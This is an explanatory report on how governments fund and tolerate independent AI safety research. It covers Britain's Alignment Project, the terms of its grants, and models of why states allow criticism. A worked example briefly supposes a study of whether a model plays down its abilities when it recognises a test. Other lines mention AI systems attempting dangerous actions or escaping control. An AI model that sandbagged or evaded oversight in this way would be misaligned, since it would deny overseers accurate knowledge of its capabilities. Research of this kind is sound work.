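# Government Funding and Tolerance of Independent AI Safety Research

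## What independent AI safety research is and how governments affect it

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. One large branch is alignment, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what their designers and users intend. Another is evaluation, which measures what a model can do, often through red teaming, or deliberately trying to make the model fail or misbehave. Researchers also study misuse, such as how much a chatbot would help someone plan a cyberattack. Much of this work focuses on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

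ETO, a project at Georgetown University that counts research papers, found no authoritative definition of AI safety research and wrote its own, which roughly covers research that helps AI systems do their intended job with few bad side effects when people use them. This includes work on bias and explainability (working out why a system gave a particular answer) but mostly leaves out public policy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, leaves out policy research entirely. Under ETO's definition, a test of whether a tax office's fraud-detection model makes mistakes would count as safety research, but a study of why ministers bought the model, or whether they should have, probably would not. A funder that used this definition would have little reason to pay for such studies of government.

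People do this work in four kinds of organisation, all of which appear on the Singapore contributor list: companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba, universities such as Oxford and Tsinghua, nonprofits such as FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, and government institutes from Britain, Japan and South Korea. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, sorts evaluators by their distance from the developer. The developer's own staff are the first party, its contractors the second, and outsiders the third. Outsiders come nearest to independence, but distance from the company is not enough. Research is independent when the body it may criticise, whether a company or a government, does not decide its questions, methods or publication.

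Five public bodies matter most in the rest of this report. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests frontier models, often before release, and funds outside research. Its American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department, which renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, as Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported. The department later renamed it again, and the new name is the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds basic research at American universities in most fields outside medicine. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research on future technology for the Pentagon. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, gets much of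 its money from government and runs the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, whose initials are also CAISI.

### Five parts of independence

Five narrow questions are usually more useful than asking whether a researcher is independent. They are who pays for the research, who sets the research question, who grants access to the model, who may stop publication, and who can dismiss the researcher.

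A research body is often independent of one organisation but not another. The British government funds the AI Security Institute (AISI), so no AI company can cut its budget. But AISI still depends on the companies for access to their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it has no legal power to make them hand over models and relies on their goodwill. Nor is AISI independent of the British state in any strong sense, because it is a directorate of a government department and its staff work for the same government whose AI policy their findings might embarrass.

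The answer to the first question can also be hidden. Mathematicians contributed to FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, without knowing that OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions. They learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). OpenAI did not employ the mathematicians and could not have fired them, but that did not solve the problem of undisclosed funding and access.

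Reformers tend to address only some of the five. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a body that would judge AI companies' answers about who controls their systems. Its independence test consists of two questions: who can remove a member, and who pays them. It also bars funders from seeing a judgement before publication, unless the funder is the organisation being judged. It does not cover access to models, because the proposed body would only read companies' answers. For a team that runs experiments, access may be the hardest of the five.

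### A worked example

An imaginary team of a professor and two postdoctoral researchers at a British university wants to know whether a frontier model plays down its abilities when it recognises a test. The team has a public grant from the Alignment Project, an AISI-led fund for alignment research, and free credits from OpenAI for running queries on its models. The terms described below are real. Each part of the team's independence can score as free, partly free or dependent.

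The team is partly independent financially. The fund covers all eligible costs, including salaries, but it normally pays monthly in arrears, after reports on milestones, according to the Alignment Project's *Clarification Questions* (2025). An official who disliked the work would therefore have regular opportunities to delay payment. The grant is also partly private. The AI Security Institute put the total available at £27 million, of which £5.6 million came from OpenAI, whose model the team is testing.

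The professor was also partly free to choose the research question. The professor thought of it, but it had to meet all five of the fund's criteria, the first of which is relevance to the fund's own aims. AISI's "research sponsors" judge the first round of proposals. One sponsor then works with each shortlisted team for a few weeks and can advise on scope and method. A separate panel makes the final assessment without the sponsor, which is a real safeguard. A weakness is that the Alignment Project's *Application Guidance* lets every funder in the coalition, including AI companies, score applications by its own criteria. Company credits can narrow the choice of question further. In Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), the company offers free credits for safety topics it considers "high priority".

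The team depends on one company, OpenAI, for access to models. OpenAI limits the credits to its publicly available models, lets them expire after 12 months, and holds safety researchers to its usual usage policies. Those policies are awkward for red teamers, whose job is to get a model to do things the policies forbid. Kevin Klyman and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven leading developers for Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) and found that none offered comprehensive protection to outside testers. Companies often blocked safety research through their terms of service, or suspended researchers who reported flaws. Researchers who test unreleased models depend on the developer even more. When OpenAI invited safety researchers to try forthcoming models, its *Early Access Terms* (2024) reserved the right to review their prompts and the model's replies, and to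 end their access.

The team could avoid the risk of a company closing its account by switching to an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anybody can download and run. The Singapore agenda puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, so the team would be studying a somewhat older level of capability.

There is weak evidence that free cloud credits draw researchers away from open-weight models. Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, linked the funding acknowledgements of 104,226 scientific papers to the AI models behind them. Papers with company cloud credits were 3.8 percentage points less likely to use an open-weight model, other things equal. Papers with only public funding were 5 points more likely to use one than papers with no identified funder. But the credits figure halves once the analysis allows for model size, and in the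 61,689 papers with complete country data it drops to 1.1 points and loses statistical significance. The papers also cover science in general, not safety research in particular. Still, the two researchers suggest a plausible mechanism, which is that a donated chip can run any model while credits only buy time on one vendor's platform.

A university cannot judge how free it will be to publish until it sees the contract. The Alignment Project told applicants that it would decide "case-by-case" whether anyone may restrict publication, depending on the funding source and the type of project. The university owns the intellectual property, and the fund takes a free licence to use it. The Alignment Project also said that its funding agreement is typically not negotiable, so a university that dislikes a clause can probably only sign or walk away. A direct partnership with a company would likely be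 worse. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that such partnerships typically require the company's approval before publication. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI systems that escape human control, offers one remedy, which is to accept companies' computing power and model access only under explicit agreements that keep the donors out of decisions about research priorities and publication.

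Neither AISI nor OpenAI, the two bodies with a stake in the result, can dismiss the professor or the postdocs, because the university employs them. The postdocs are less secure if their salaries come from the grant, since their jobs may end with it. All three have a reason to stay at the university, because the fund ends its agreement if the lead researcher moves to another one, and OpenAI will not transfer credits to a new institution. A quarrel with the university could therefore end the study, even though the university has no stake in the findings.

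Averaging these scores would be misleading, because a team with full freedom on four parts still has no study if it cannot access the model. A better test is whether any one body controls enough of the parts to suppress an unwelcome result. In this case, OpenAI can end the experiment but probably has little control over data already on the team's computers. The state cannot switch off the model, but it might be able to hold back the paper, depending on a clause that the applicants have not yet seen.

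### Funding is not the same as tolerance

Tolerance is a government's choice not to stop research, punish it or cut off its resources, even though it could. A government can tolerate a nonprofit for years without funding it, and it can fund a laboratory generously but then withhold the laboratory's report.

Active support is at one end of the range. For example, The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the British government announced a further £120 million for AISI in October 2026. Permission comes next, where the state spends little or nothing but makes clear that researchers may go ahead. Computer security researchers have had this for some time. Stanford HAI notes that the US Justice Department has safeguards for people who probe ordinary software in good faith. AI safety researchers had nothing comparable in March 2024, when more than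 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise or law that shields researchers who follow set rules from lawsuits, prosecution and bans.

Governments can also hinder independent research by neglecting it. In July 2023, AI companies pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report problems in their systems. According to Stanford HAI, more than a year later the companies had kept the pledge unevenly, and some still banned this research in their terms. No official had forbidden the research, but researchers whose accounts were suspended were not much better off than if one had.

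Suppression is the extreme case, in which a state uses its power against research because of what the research has found or might find. The state may prosecute or fire researchers, classify their work, or cut their funding. Funding cuts are the hardest of these to judge from outside, because only motive distinguishes a grant that officials cancel over its findings from one they cut as part of a general budget reduction, and officials seldom record their motives.

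### Four levers

Governments move research along this range with four levers: money, access, law and publication.

Funding determines who can do the research, and calls for proposals also shape the questions they study. Most governments have little control over access to developers' systems. Britain depends on developers' goodwill, and NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, describes the institute's task as making voluntary agreements and serving as industry's main contact in government. Access granted to a state institute does not extend to university researchers, who still need the developer's permission, as *The California Report* makes clear.

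The law can treat an unauthorised test as a crime or a breach of contract, or it can protect the tester. Secrecy and export laws also determine who may see certain results. Governments influence publication less visibly, through clauses in grant agreements or control of their own institutes, as in the halt to CAISI's public reports. Dismissal is not counted as a separate lever because a government can dismiss its own staff directly, and can affect other employers' staff only through one of the four levers, usually money.

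### Criticism of companies and criticism of the state

Critical research is research whose findings may count against a product, policy or programme that a powerful body favours.

Governments have good reasons to welcome criticism of AI companies. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created AISI, told The New York Times in a report that also ran in The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. AISI's red team has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and it reports them to the developers, who try to fix them. The state gets a safer product and some credit, while the company pays for the repair. Governments also have an economic motive, because those that want hospitals and banks to buy AI want somebody credible to have checked it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*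 (2026), from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including Britain and the United States, calls outside evaluators "crucial to supporting trusted adoption".

These incentives reverse when the research examines the state's own use or promotion of AI. A finding that a welfare office's model wrongly stops people's benefits, or that a minister's forecast of growth from AI has no evidence behind it, hurts the people with the power to help or hinder the research. Researchers who criticize a company can hope for the state's support, while those who criticize the state can still turn to courts, legislatures, the press and private donors. But a ministry can withhold its data more easily than any of these can force their release. This is an argument from incentives, and governments do not always resist scrutiny, since some pay auditors to find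 fault with them.

The two kinds of criticism also become hard to separate once a government has tied its policy to the industry's success. When Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the American institute in June 2025, the announcement included a complaint that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed in the name of national security. Nextgov reported that the renamed centre would keep evaluating safety but pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI and support the administration's light-touch approach to regulation. Under such a policy, a damaging test result for an American model is awkward for the government as well as the company, though the government might have welcomed the same result a year earlier.

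## Why a government would pay for research that may embarrass it

The usual argument for spending public money on research is that private firms fund too little of it because most of the benefit goes to other people. Two American economists, Richard Nelson in 1959 and Kenneth Arrow in 1962, made this argument. It explains much of the public spending on AI safety, but it leaves out the political damage from a finding the government dislikes, which political scientists have modelled in their work on censorship.

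### The economic case

Suppose a research project costs 10 and produces a total benefit of 40. The firm that pays for it captures 15% of the benefit, or 6, and the other 34 goes to rivals who copy the idea and customers who get better products. The firm would lose 4, so neither it nor any other firm in the same position funds the project, and society misses a net gain of 30.

A benefit of four times the cost is realistic for innovation in general. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) estimates that the benefits are many multiples of the cost, even on conservative assumptions. The Washington think tank ITIF (2020) reported the paper's low-end figure as four dollars for every dollar invested. These are averages for the whole economy, and safety research could do better or worse.

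Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, attributed underinvestment in research to the nature of information. Research is risky, and insuring a firm against failure would weaken its incentive to succeed. The results are also hard to own. If a firm discovers that a metal resists heat, other inventors will test related metals, and the discoverer will earn little or nothing from what they find. Finally, a discovery costs the same to make however many people use it, so charging for it excludes some people who would have benefited. Arrow expected underinvestment to be worst in basic research, whose main use is in further research, and concluded that government or some other body outside the profit system would have to pay.

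Even a government that cared only about revenue might fund this research, because it can tax the missing 34. *R&D is a huge externality, so why do markets do so much*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point and adds that governments cannot tax benefits that go abroad. If taxes take 35% of the benefit, the treasury gets back 14 for the 10 it spends. If half the benefit goes to other countries, it gets back only 7. A medium-sized country therefore has a reason to share the cost, as Britain does in the Alignment Project, whose backers include public bodies in Canada and Australia.

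The economic case for funding is also a case for publication. People can only use a result if they know about it, and Arrow argued that information which costs nothing to pass on should be free to everyone. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, recalled that in his 1959 paper he preferred universities and public laboratories to company ones for basic research, because they were much more likely to make their findings fully public. A government that pays for a study and then suppresses it has spent the 10 it cost and lost most of the 40 in benefits. There are exceptions where publication could do harm, such as a working method for misusing a model.

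Economists have debated the case for public research funding for decades. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) lists serious theoretical objections to public research subsidies but concludes that the evidence still supports the general case for them. Nelson came to think that "market failure" was a one-sided explanation, because universities and public agencies do research for reasons of their own, not only to correct market failures. His argument applies to AI, since a government may want its own inspectors whether or not a market would have supplied some.

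### Where safety research fits

In the example, a firm breaks even if it captures 25% of the benefit. Firms probably capture more than that from a lot of safety research. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites hallucination, where a chatbot presents made-up claims as fact. Customers notice it, and unreliability slows the use of AI in areas such as core banking, so a firm that solved it would gain a large advantage over its rivals. If that firm captured 30% of the benefit, it would earn 12 on an outlay of 10, and a public grant would mostly replace money it was going to spend anyway.

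A company that spends heavily to reduce a small and uncertain chance of catastrophe has little to show its customers and may lose ground to competitors. As evidence that companies neglect such risks, Trout cites press reports that leading developers rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. When the survey's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, the total stayed the same but fewer people chose "much more". Trout infers that catastrophic risks are the neglected part. This is suggestive at best, since the experts gave opinions about priorities and did not measure what companies spend. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, proposes compulsory insurance as another way to fund safety research,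 but still calls public grants essential.

Exploratory research also fits the public-goods model well. Developers have kept refining their existing training methods, but many experts doubt that refinements will be enough for much more capable systems. Some want new designs with mathematical guarantees of safety. A firm that tried to invent one would pay the full upfront cost, while its competitors could use the published results for free.

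Safety research also takes computing power that companies could use for other things. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that initially gives 50% of its computing power to research on stronger models, 5% to safety research and 45% to paying customers. In one scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety, and using more of it early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. Gan assumed the 75%, so the result is not a forecast, but it shows why a company might hold back, since its own customers lose service while everybody shares the benefit. Gan also notes that safety work can advance capabilities, which makes companies more willing to do it but can also bring the danger forward.

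Critical research is a harder case than any of these, because the firm's share of the benefit can be negative. If a study shows that a chatbot helps attackers and the developer loses 5 in sales, the developer would pay up to 5 to stop the study. A government can fund the study because it does not sell the chatbot, but its own share can be negative too. Suppose the treasury expects its 14 from a study that costs 10, but ministers would pay 10 to avoid the political damage they expect. The study is then worth only 4 to the government, so the government will not fund it, although society would still gain 40.

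### The reasons officials give

British ministers talk mostly about trust. When OpenAI and Microsoft joined the Alignment Project in February 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said, "We can only unlock the full power of AI if people trust it," and called trust one of the biggest barriers to adoption. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the announcement from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, connected alignment research with productivity, faster medical scans and new jobs. David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, said that strong safety foundations had put Britain in a position to start realising the benefits of AI.

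The trust argument gives a government some reason to accept bad news, because a test that no model can fail won't reassure anyone for long. But a minister who wants hospitals to buy AI next year will also hope that the models pass. Ministers choose the reasons they give in a press release for an audience, so Narayan's words are better evidence of what the government wanted people to hear than of why it funded the research.

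Another motive in the same announcement is Britain's international reputation. DSIT timed the announcement for the last day of an international AI summit in India and wrote of "cementing the UK's position as a world leader in frontier AI research". This motive could help independent researchers a little, since foreign governments and scientists would notice if British tests became too lenient. It could also give the government more reason to launch research programmes than to heed their findings.

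Governments also want information that companies will not volunteer. Rishi Sunak made this point when he said that companies cannot mark their own homework. Arrow described a related problem for anyone buying information, who cannot know what it is worth before seeing it and has no need to pay afterwards. When a regulator asks a developer about its model's faults, the developer also has reasons to keep quiet. Outside tests partly avoid both problems. OpenAI endorsed them in the British announcement, which was easy to do because it was helping to pay for the fund. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at the company, said "we need independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches".

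National security is the motive that most complicates publication. DSIT calls alignment "crucial for the security of advanced AI systems". An official who worries about hostile states or criminals wants to learn of a model's weaknesses before they do, which is an excellent reason to fund the research but often also a reason to keep the results secret. A government may be content with a private briefing if it cares mostly about security, but it has to publish at least some results if its main concern is public trust.

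### The reasons to refuse

The first worry is that safety research will slow a national industry. US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick expressed a similar concern when he complained about "censorship and regulations". In Gan's model, the effect depends on where the computing power for safety comes from. A developer that takes it from research on stronger models delays each new capability, while one that takes it from customers gives them less service but still releases new models on time. A university team that uses public computers takes no computing power from the developer, so this worry is a weak argument against research grants. It is a better argument against what a finding might lead to, such as a delayed release or a new law, and officials who expect such consequences may oppose the research because of them.

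Other officials doubt that the risks are real. If they are right, the research is worth less. In Gan's scenarios, the same shift of computing power reduces the probability of catastrophe by 24 percentage points when that probability starts at 75%, and by only 11 points when it starts at 25%. But doubt is also a reason to investigate. Arrow argued that when little is known, research should begin with a wide variety of studies and drop the less promising ones as information comes in. By this reasoning, officials who think the risk is probably small should still pay for a number of cheap projects, unless they are certain that there is no risk.

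In theory, a government should fund research until the last pound does as much good there as it would elsewhere. Arrow thought this calculation was even less reliable for research than for public works, and that at best a government could go by past returns. AI safety is a young field with few past returns to show, and its greatest success would be a disaster that never happened. Arrow also reported that Charles Hitch, a colleague at the RAND Corporation, thought governments were biased against risky research and centralised research too much.

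A tight budget also makes company money, such as OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project, more attractive. Researchers in other fields have measured whether such money biases results, a pattern known as the funding effect.

### Why rulers sometimes allow criticism

Political scientists have studied why a dictator would allow any bad news at all, which is a more extreme version of the problem. If a dictator could silence every critic but does not, he presumably benefits from tolerating some of them.

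Lorentzen (2014), in *China's Strategic Censorship*, argues that the return is better local government. An authoritarian ruler cannot easily see which local officials are corrupt, and investigative journalists can help. The danger is that they also show citizens how many other people are unhappy. An early draft, Lorentzen (2009), in *Deliberately Incomplete Press Censorship*, sets out the mechanism as a game:

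1. The ruler sets a limit on the amount of bad news, a wage for local officials, and a punishment for any official whose district gets a bad report.
2. Each official who has a chance to be corrupt decides whether to take it. Corruption makes it more likely that the district will do badly, but honest officials can have bad luck too, because the national economy also matters.
3. Journalists report on districts that are doing badly until they reach the limit, and then the censors stop them.
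4. The ruler punishes the officials whose districts were in the news.
5. People in the struggling districts look at the total amount of bad news and decide whether to revolt. The more districts join, the better the chance of success.

Invented numbers can illustrate why the ruler wants journalists. Suppose corruption is worth 10 to an official, and journalists expose 40% of corrupt officials and, through bad luck, 20% of honest ones. Corruption then adds 20 percentage points to the risk of punishment, so deterring it requires a punishment of at least 50. If tighter censorship halves both rates, the punishment must be at least 100. Lorentzen assumes that the burden on the ruler of punishing officials rises faster than the severity of the punishment, and finds that a freer press makes it easier for the ruler to keep government honest. If nothing else mattered, even a dictator would want free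 reporting on local officials.

The threat of revolt stops this. Suppose censors let journalists report problems in at most 15% of districts. If 10% are doing badly, journalists report them all, and everyone can see that a revolt would attract few people. If 30% are doing badly, the reports stop at 15%, and citizens know only that the true figure is at least that high. They stay at home as long as the turnout they expect, averaged over everything the censors might be hiding, is too low. If the ruler sets the limit too high, reaching it becomes a signal to revolt. A ruler who wants to use the press against corruption therefore chooses the highest safe limit or, if willing to risk a revolt, no limit.

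In the draft, the ruler fixes the limit in advance, so censorship begins only when there is a lot of bad news. In the published article, the ruler adjusts how much reporting to allow according to the level of social tension. The article also finds that the ruler may give journalists less freedom when more information gets out through channels outside the ruler's control, such as the internet.

Censorship also keeps information from the censor. A ruler who stops the reports at 15% does not learn about the other struggling districts, and some corrupt officials escape. *A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2022) also describes a government that limits censorship in order to stay informed. That government then decides whether to repress its citizens, so a ruler's willingness to hear bad news does not always benefit them.

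Lorentzen points to several Chinese cases that fit the model. In 2000 the newspaper Southern Weekend revealed that faulty blood donation had infected whole villages in Henan with HIV, often with the connivance of local officials. In 2007 a television journalist exposed forced labour in brick kilns in Shanxi. The propaganda authorities often let journalists investigate such incidents for a while and then told them to stop. Journalists knew that they could criticise low-level officials and report on solvable problems, but could not challenge the central role of the Communist Party. These cases support the model less than they seem to, because Lorentzen designed it with China in mind. However, *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) and *Dilemma of Criticism* (Shao, 2018) also report more room for complaints about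 performance than for political threats.

Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin asked which dictators most need this kind of help in *Why Resource-poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009). The dictator in their model also needs the media to find out whether officials are doing their jobs, and risks letting citizens learn too much. A dictator without oil depends on a productive economy, which needs competent officials, so free media are worth the risk. A dictator with plenty of oil can tolerate bad officials. The three economists compared countries over time and found that oil-rich ones had less free media, especially among non-democracies. Lorentzen, describing an earlier version of the paper, writes that the oil-rich dictator uses secret police to watch officials instead, and adds that a free press becomes more attractive to a ruler when the secret police are weak.

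### A simple condition for tolerance

Democratic ministers fear election defeats more than revolts, but they face a similar choice about research. The illustrative condition below borrows from both models but appears in neither, and all the numbers are invented.

An official who has the power to stop a study compares what happens if it goes ahead with what happens if it does not. The study might find a real problem, and the government might then act and avoid some harm. The study might also give the government's opponents something to rally around, which has a political cost. If the official can stop the study without any consequences, neither of these things happens. The official should therefore tolerate the study when:

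**chance of a real finding × harm avoided × chance of acting on it > chance the finding mobilises opponents × political cost**

The harm here is the harm the official cares about, which may be less than the harm to the public. The chance of mobilising opponents includes false alarms, because a mistaken finding can also cause a scandal. For the official to fund the study and not just allow it, the left side must exceed the right by at least the cost of the grant. A government will therefore tolerate some research that it will not fund.

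Suppose a public institute wants to test whether a company's chatbot helps people plan cyberattacks. There is a 50% chance that the test finds a real weakness and an 80% chance that the developer then fixes it, which would avoid harm valued at 200. The expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.8 × 200 = 80. There is also a 10% chance that opponents use the finding against the government, which would do harm valued at 100, so the expected harm is 10. A government official should allow the test and would pay up to 70 for it.

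In another example, a university team wants to know whether a welfare ministry's fraud-detection model wrongly stops people's benefits. The chance of a real finding is again 50%. The minister values the harm avoided at 60 but has praised the system in public, so the chance of acting is only 20%. The left side is 6. The chance of mobilising opponents is 60% and the damage would be 50, so the right side is 30. The minister would rather not have the study, and can probably prevent it by refusing to share the data.

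Two changes could lead the minister to allow the welfare study. First, if the team agreed to report only to the minister, the chance of mobilising opponents might fall to 10%. The right side would then be 5, and the minister would accept the study, though the public would learn nothing from it. Second, if refusing the data would lead to a court case or a newspaper scandal that harmed the minister by more than 24, letting the study go ahead would be the less harmful choice. Courts and journalists can protect research in this way without persuading the minister that it is useful.

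If officials do reason roughly like this, several things should show up in the evidence:

- Governments should give researchers more freedom to study companies than to study ministries, and the difference should shrink where a government has tied its own reputation to the AI industry.
- They should restrict publication more often than research. Private reports and delayed papers should be more common than outright bans.
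- Research that leads to a repair should be safer than research that only shows a policy was a mistake. Lorentzen's draft gives a further reason to expect this. Its ruler can make a believable promise to allow bad news only while using that news to discipline officials.
- Tolerance should fall when the political stakes rise, for example before an election or after an AI accident, even if the research itself has not changed.
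- Governments with good information of their own should need outsiders less. This follows from the argument about oil and secret police, and it is an uncomfortable prediction for anyone who hopes that a strong state testing institute will make life easier for independent researchers.

Some evidence would count against the condition. If a government cut research on companies and ministries equally, as part of general savings, a tight budget would be a simpler explanation. If ministries regularly paid for and published damaging studies of their favourite programmes, with no court or parliament forcing them to, then either the studies do less political damage than the condition implies or officials care about something else. Some officials surely do, since public servants can have legal duties and a professional belief in honest evidence.

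### Governments are not single actors

Lorentzen treats the central government as a "unitary actor", with one set of interests. Real governments, including China's, are less unified. The draft notes that most investigative reports met objections only from the local governments they criticised, while the central government let them pass. Tai (2014), in *China's Media Censorship*, studied 1,403 secret censorship directives and found that the authorities had moved over time from banning reports towards guiding them, but enforced this softer approach unevenly.

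The condition therefore applies to individual officials, and the ones who matter are those who can stop the study. A finance minister who suspects that the welfare ministry's model wastes money might be delighted to see it tested. But if the welfare ministry holds the only copy of the data, its minister's own weighing of gains and losses still decides whether the study goes ahead. Divided government can help researchers who need just one willing funder, because they can try another department when the first refuses, but it hurts those who need several approvals, because any one official can say no.

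### Officials do not know what research will find

The condition also assumes that officials can estimate the chances before the work begins, which they often cannot. In 2006 Nelson wrote that he and Arrow had put too much faith in neat probabilities, and that in many cases the people involved had not imagined what eventually happened. The political effects are no easier to predict, and rulers who try to estimate how much a piece of criticism will harm them are mostly guessing. *Information Control* (Talgatova, 2026), a review of research on censorship and propaganda, concludes that the field still lacks a definitive understanding of their long-term effects on public opinion and regime stability.

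Officials in this position probably rely on rough categories. Arrow expected a buyer who cannot inspect information in advance to judge it by the average value of similar information in the past. Similarly, an official might approve "alignment research" as harmless and technical but be wary of anything with "welfare" in the title. Some embarrassing research will get public money because nobody expected it to be embarrassing.

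A government has less reason to allow publication once it knows the result. Suppose the welfare study went ahead and found that the model does stop benefits wrongly. The minister can now fix the model quietly, so publishing the paper would bring the minister almost no further benefit and all of the political damage. Officials who sincerely promised to allow publication may therefore want to break the promise. The same problem appears in Lorentzen's draft, where a ruler who can lower the limit after seeing the bad news will always want to, and citizens know this, so they do not believe in the limit. A promise to researchers is worth much more if it binds the government before anyone knows the result, which in practice means writing it into the grant agreement.

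## Public grants in Britain, Canada and Europe

AISI put the selection rules and a standard agreement for Britain's Alignment Project online for applicants, so the project is a good place to look for a written promise of freedom to publish.

### From 800 applications to 60 grants

The fund opened on 30 July 2025 with £15 million, according to *The Alignment Project*, AISI's listing on the government's grants website. Its backers included AISI, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, two British public research funders (UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, or ARIA), Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and several private funds.

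Researchers in any country could apply through a university, nonprofit or company. They had six weeks to fill in a short form, with 500 words for the research problem and 200 for the budget. More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI asked 101 applicants for full proposals. On 20 February 2026, about three months later than originally planned, DSIT announced 60 winners in eight countries. Roughly one applicant in 13 received a grant. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The fund had grown to £27 million by then, so the average grant was about £450,000.

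The fund grew because the first £15 million was not enough. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, wrote that he and the alignment team had found about 100 very promising applications but were £13 million to £17 million short. New partners, including OpenAI, Microsoft and an Australian government department, contributed £12 million, slightly less than the low end of Irving's estimate. 41 shortlisted proposals still went without a grant, though some may have been rejected for their quality.

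### Who chose the winners

AISI's own staff reduced more than 800 applications to 101, so about seven in eight never reached the panel that was independent of AISI's research sponsors. That panel assessed the full proposals, and a selection board then made the final decisions.

AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that sponsors stayed off the panel to avoid "advocacy bias", the risk that a sponsor would champion a team they had coached. This rule makes the contest between shortlisted teams fairer, but it does little to stop an official who dislikes a topic from rejecting a proposal in the first round. Applicants rejected at that stage got no individual feedback, so they could not have known if this had happened. This does not show that any official did so, and AISI's scientists had good reasons of their own to pick strong proposals.

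The field is also small enough that some of the fund's advisers have ties to grantees or AI developers. Yoshua Bengio is one of the best-known AI researchers and would be an obvious choice to advise almost any alignment fund, but he also founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won a grant from this one to develop a safer kind of AI system. Another adviser, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind. AISI says the advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus, which is different from judging proposals, and it told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first quality review onwards.

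### What the fund asks for and what it gives

Grantees receive cloud computing, credits for querying commercial models, and help from AISI's researchers. Start-ups can also get venture capital. Reporting typically includes monthly calls with the research sponsor. A good sponsor probably helps a mathematician who is new to alignment a lot, but the calls also mean that a team with an awkward result will often have discussed it with a government scientist before anyone else hears of it.

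The call for proposals set two challenges, which were to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and to design systems that do not try. AISI's *Our priority research areas* describes the aim as developing "mitigations", or ways to reduce the risk. Policy studies that fitted the priorities and projects that investigated new threats were also eligible. The "actionable" criterion in AISI's *How to apply* includes giving some thought to what industry or regulators need.

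Such a call allows plenty of research that embarrasses a company but has almost no room for the welfare study described earlier. This fits the prediction that governments prefer studies of companies to studies of themselves, and prefer research that leads to a fix over research that only finds fault. This is only weak evidence for the prediction, because a fund for alignment research would have roughly this scope whatever ministers feared.

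### What the grant agreement allows

DSIT's standard agreement covers only the projects the department itself funds, and other funders in the coalition can set different terms. The agreement partly settles whether the state could hold back the professor's paper in the earlier worked example.

The terms on publication are fairly good. A research grant can pay the cost of publishing and publicising the results, and of giving evidence to parliamentary committees. The standard text does not require DSIT's approval before a paper appears. DSIT's licence to use the results in support of other projects also lets it publish them.

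The confidentiality clause is less clear. Researchers need written consent to disclose confidential information that belongs to DSIT, and the definition of confidential information includes anything "developed by the Parties in the course of delivering the Funded Activities". Since the university owns what its researchers produce, the clause probably doesn't apply to their findings. A result they produced jointly with an AISI scientist would be harder to classify.

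The agreement also bans spending the grant on lobbying, which it defines as attempts to influence Parliament, government, or legislative or regulatory action. A researcher can use the grant to tell a committee of MPs that a safety method fails, but not to campaign for a law against relying on it.

DSIT keeps a lot of control over the money. It can change the amount of the grant or the scope of the work with reasonable written notice, while the university may not change the work at all. Either side can end the agreement without a reason on 30 working days' notice. The agreement's complaints procedure excludes university complaints about DSIT withholding money or ending the grant.

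The most worrying term for critical research lets DSIT declare a default if any director or employee of the university "brings the Authority [DSIT] into disrepute" during the funding period. The agreement does not define disrepute, and the clause applies even to employees with no connection to the project. It is probably meant to deal with misconduct, since the same sentence covers dishonest acts, but an official could argue that a damaging paper is a default too.

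DSIT's power to declare a default matters more than its right to end the grant early. Suppose a university has received and spent £300,000 of a £450,000 grant when its researchers publish something that embarrasses ministers. If DSIT ends the agreement without giving a reason, the university loses most of the remaining £150,000 but does not have to repay the £300,000. If DSIT declares a default, it can also demand the £300,000 back. It would first have to give the university a chance to put things right, unless it decided the damage was beyond repair.

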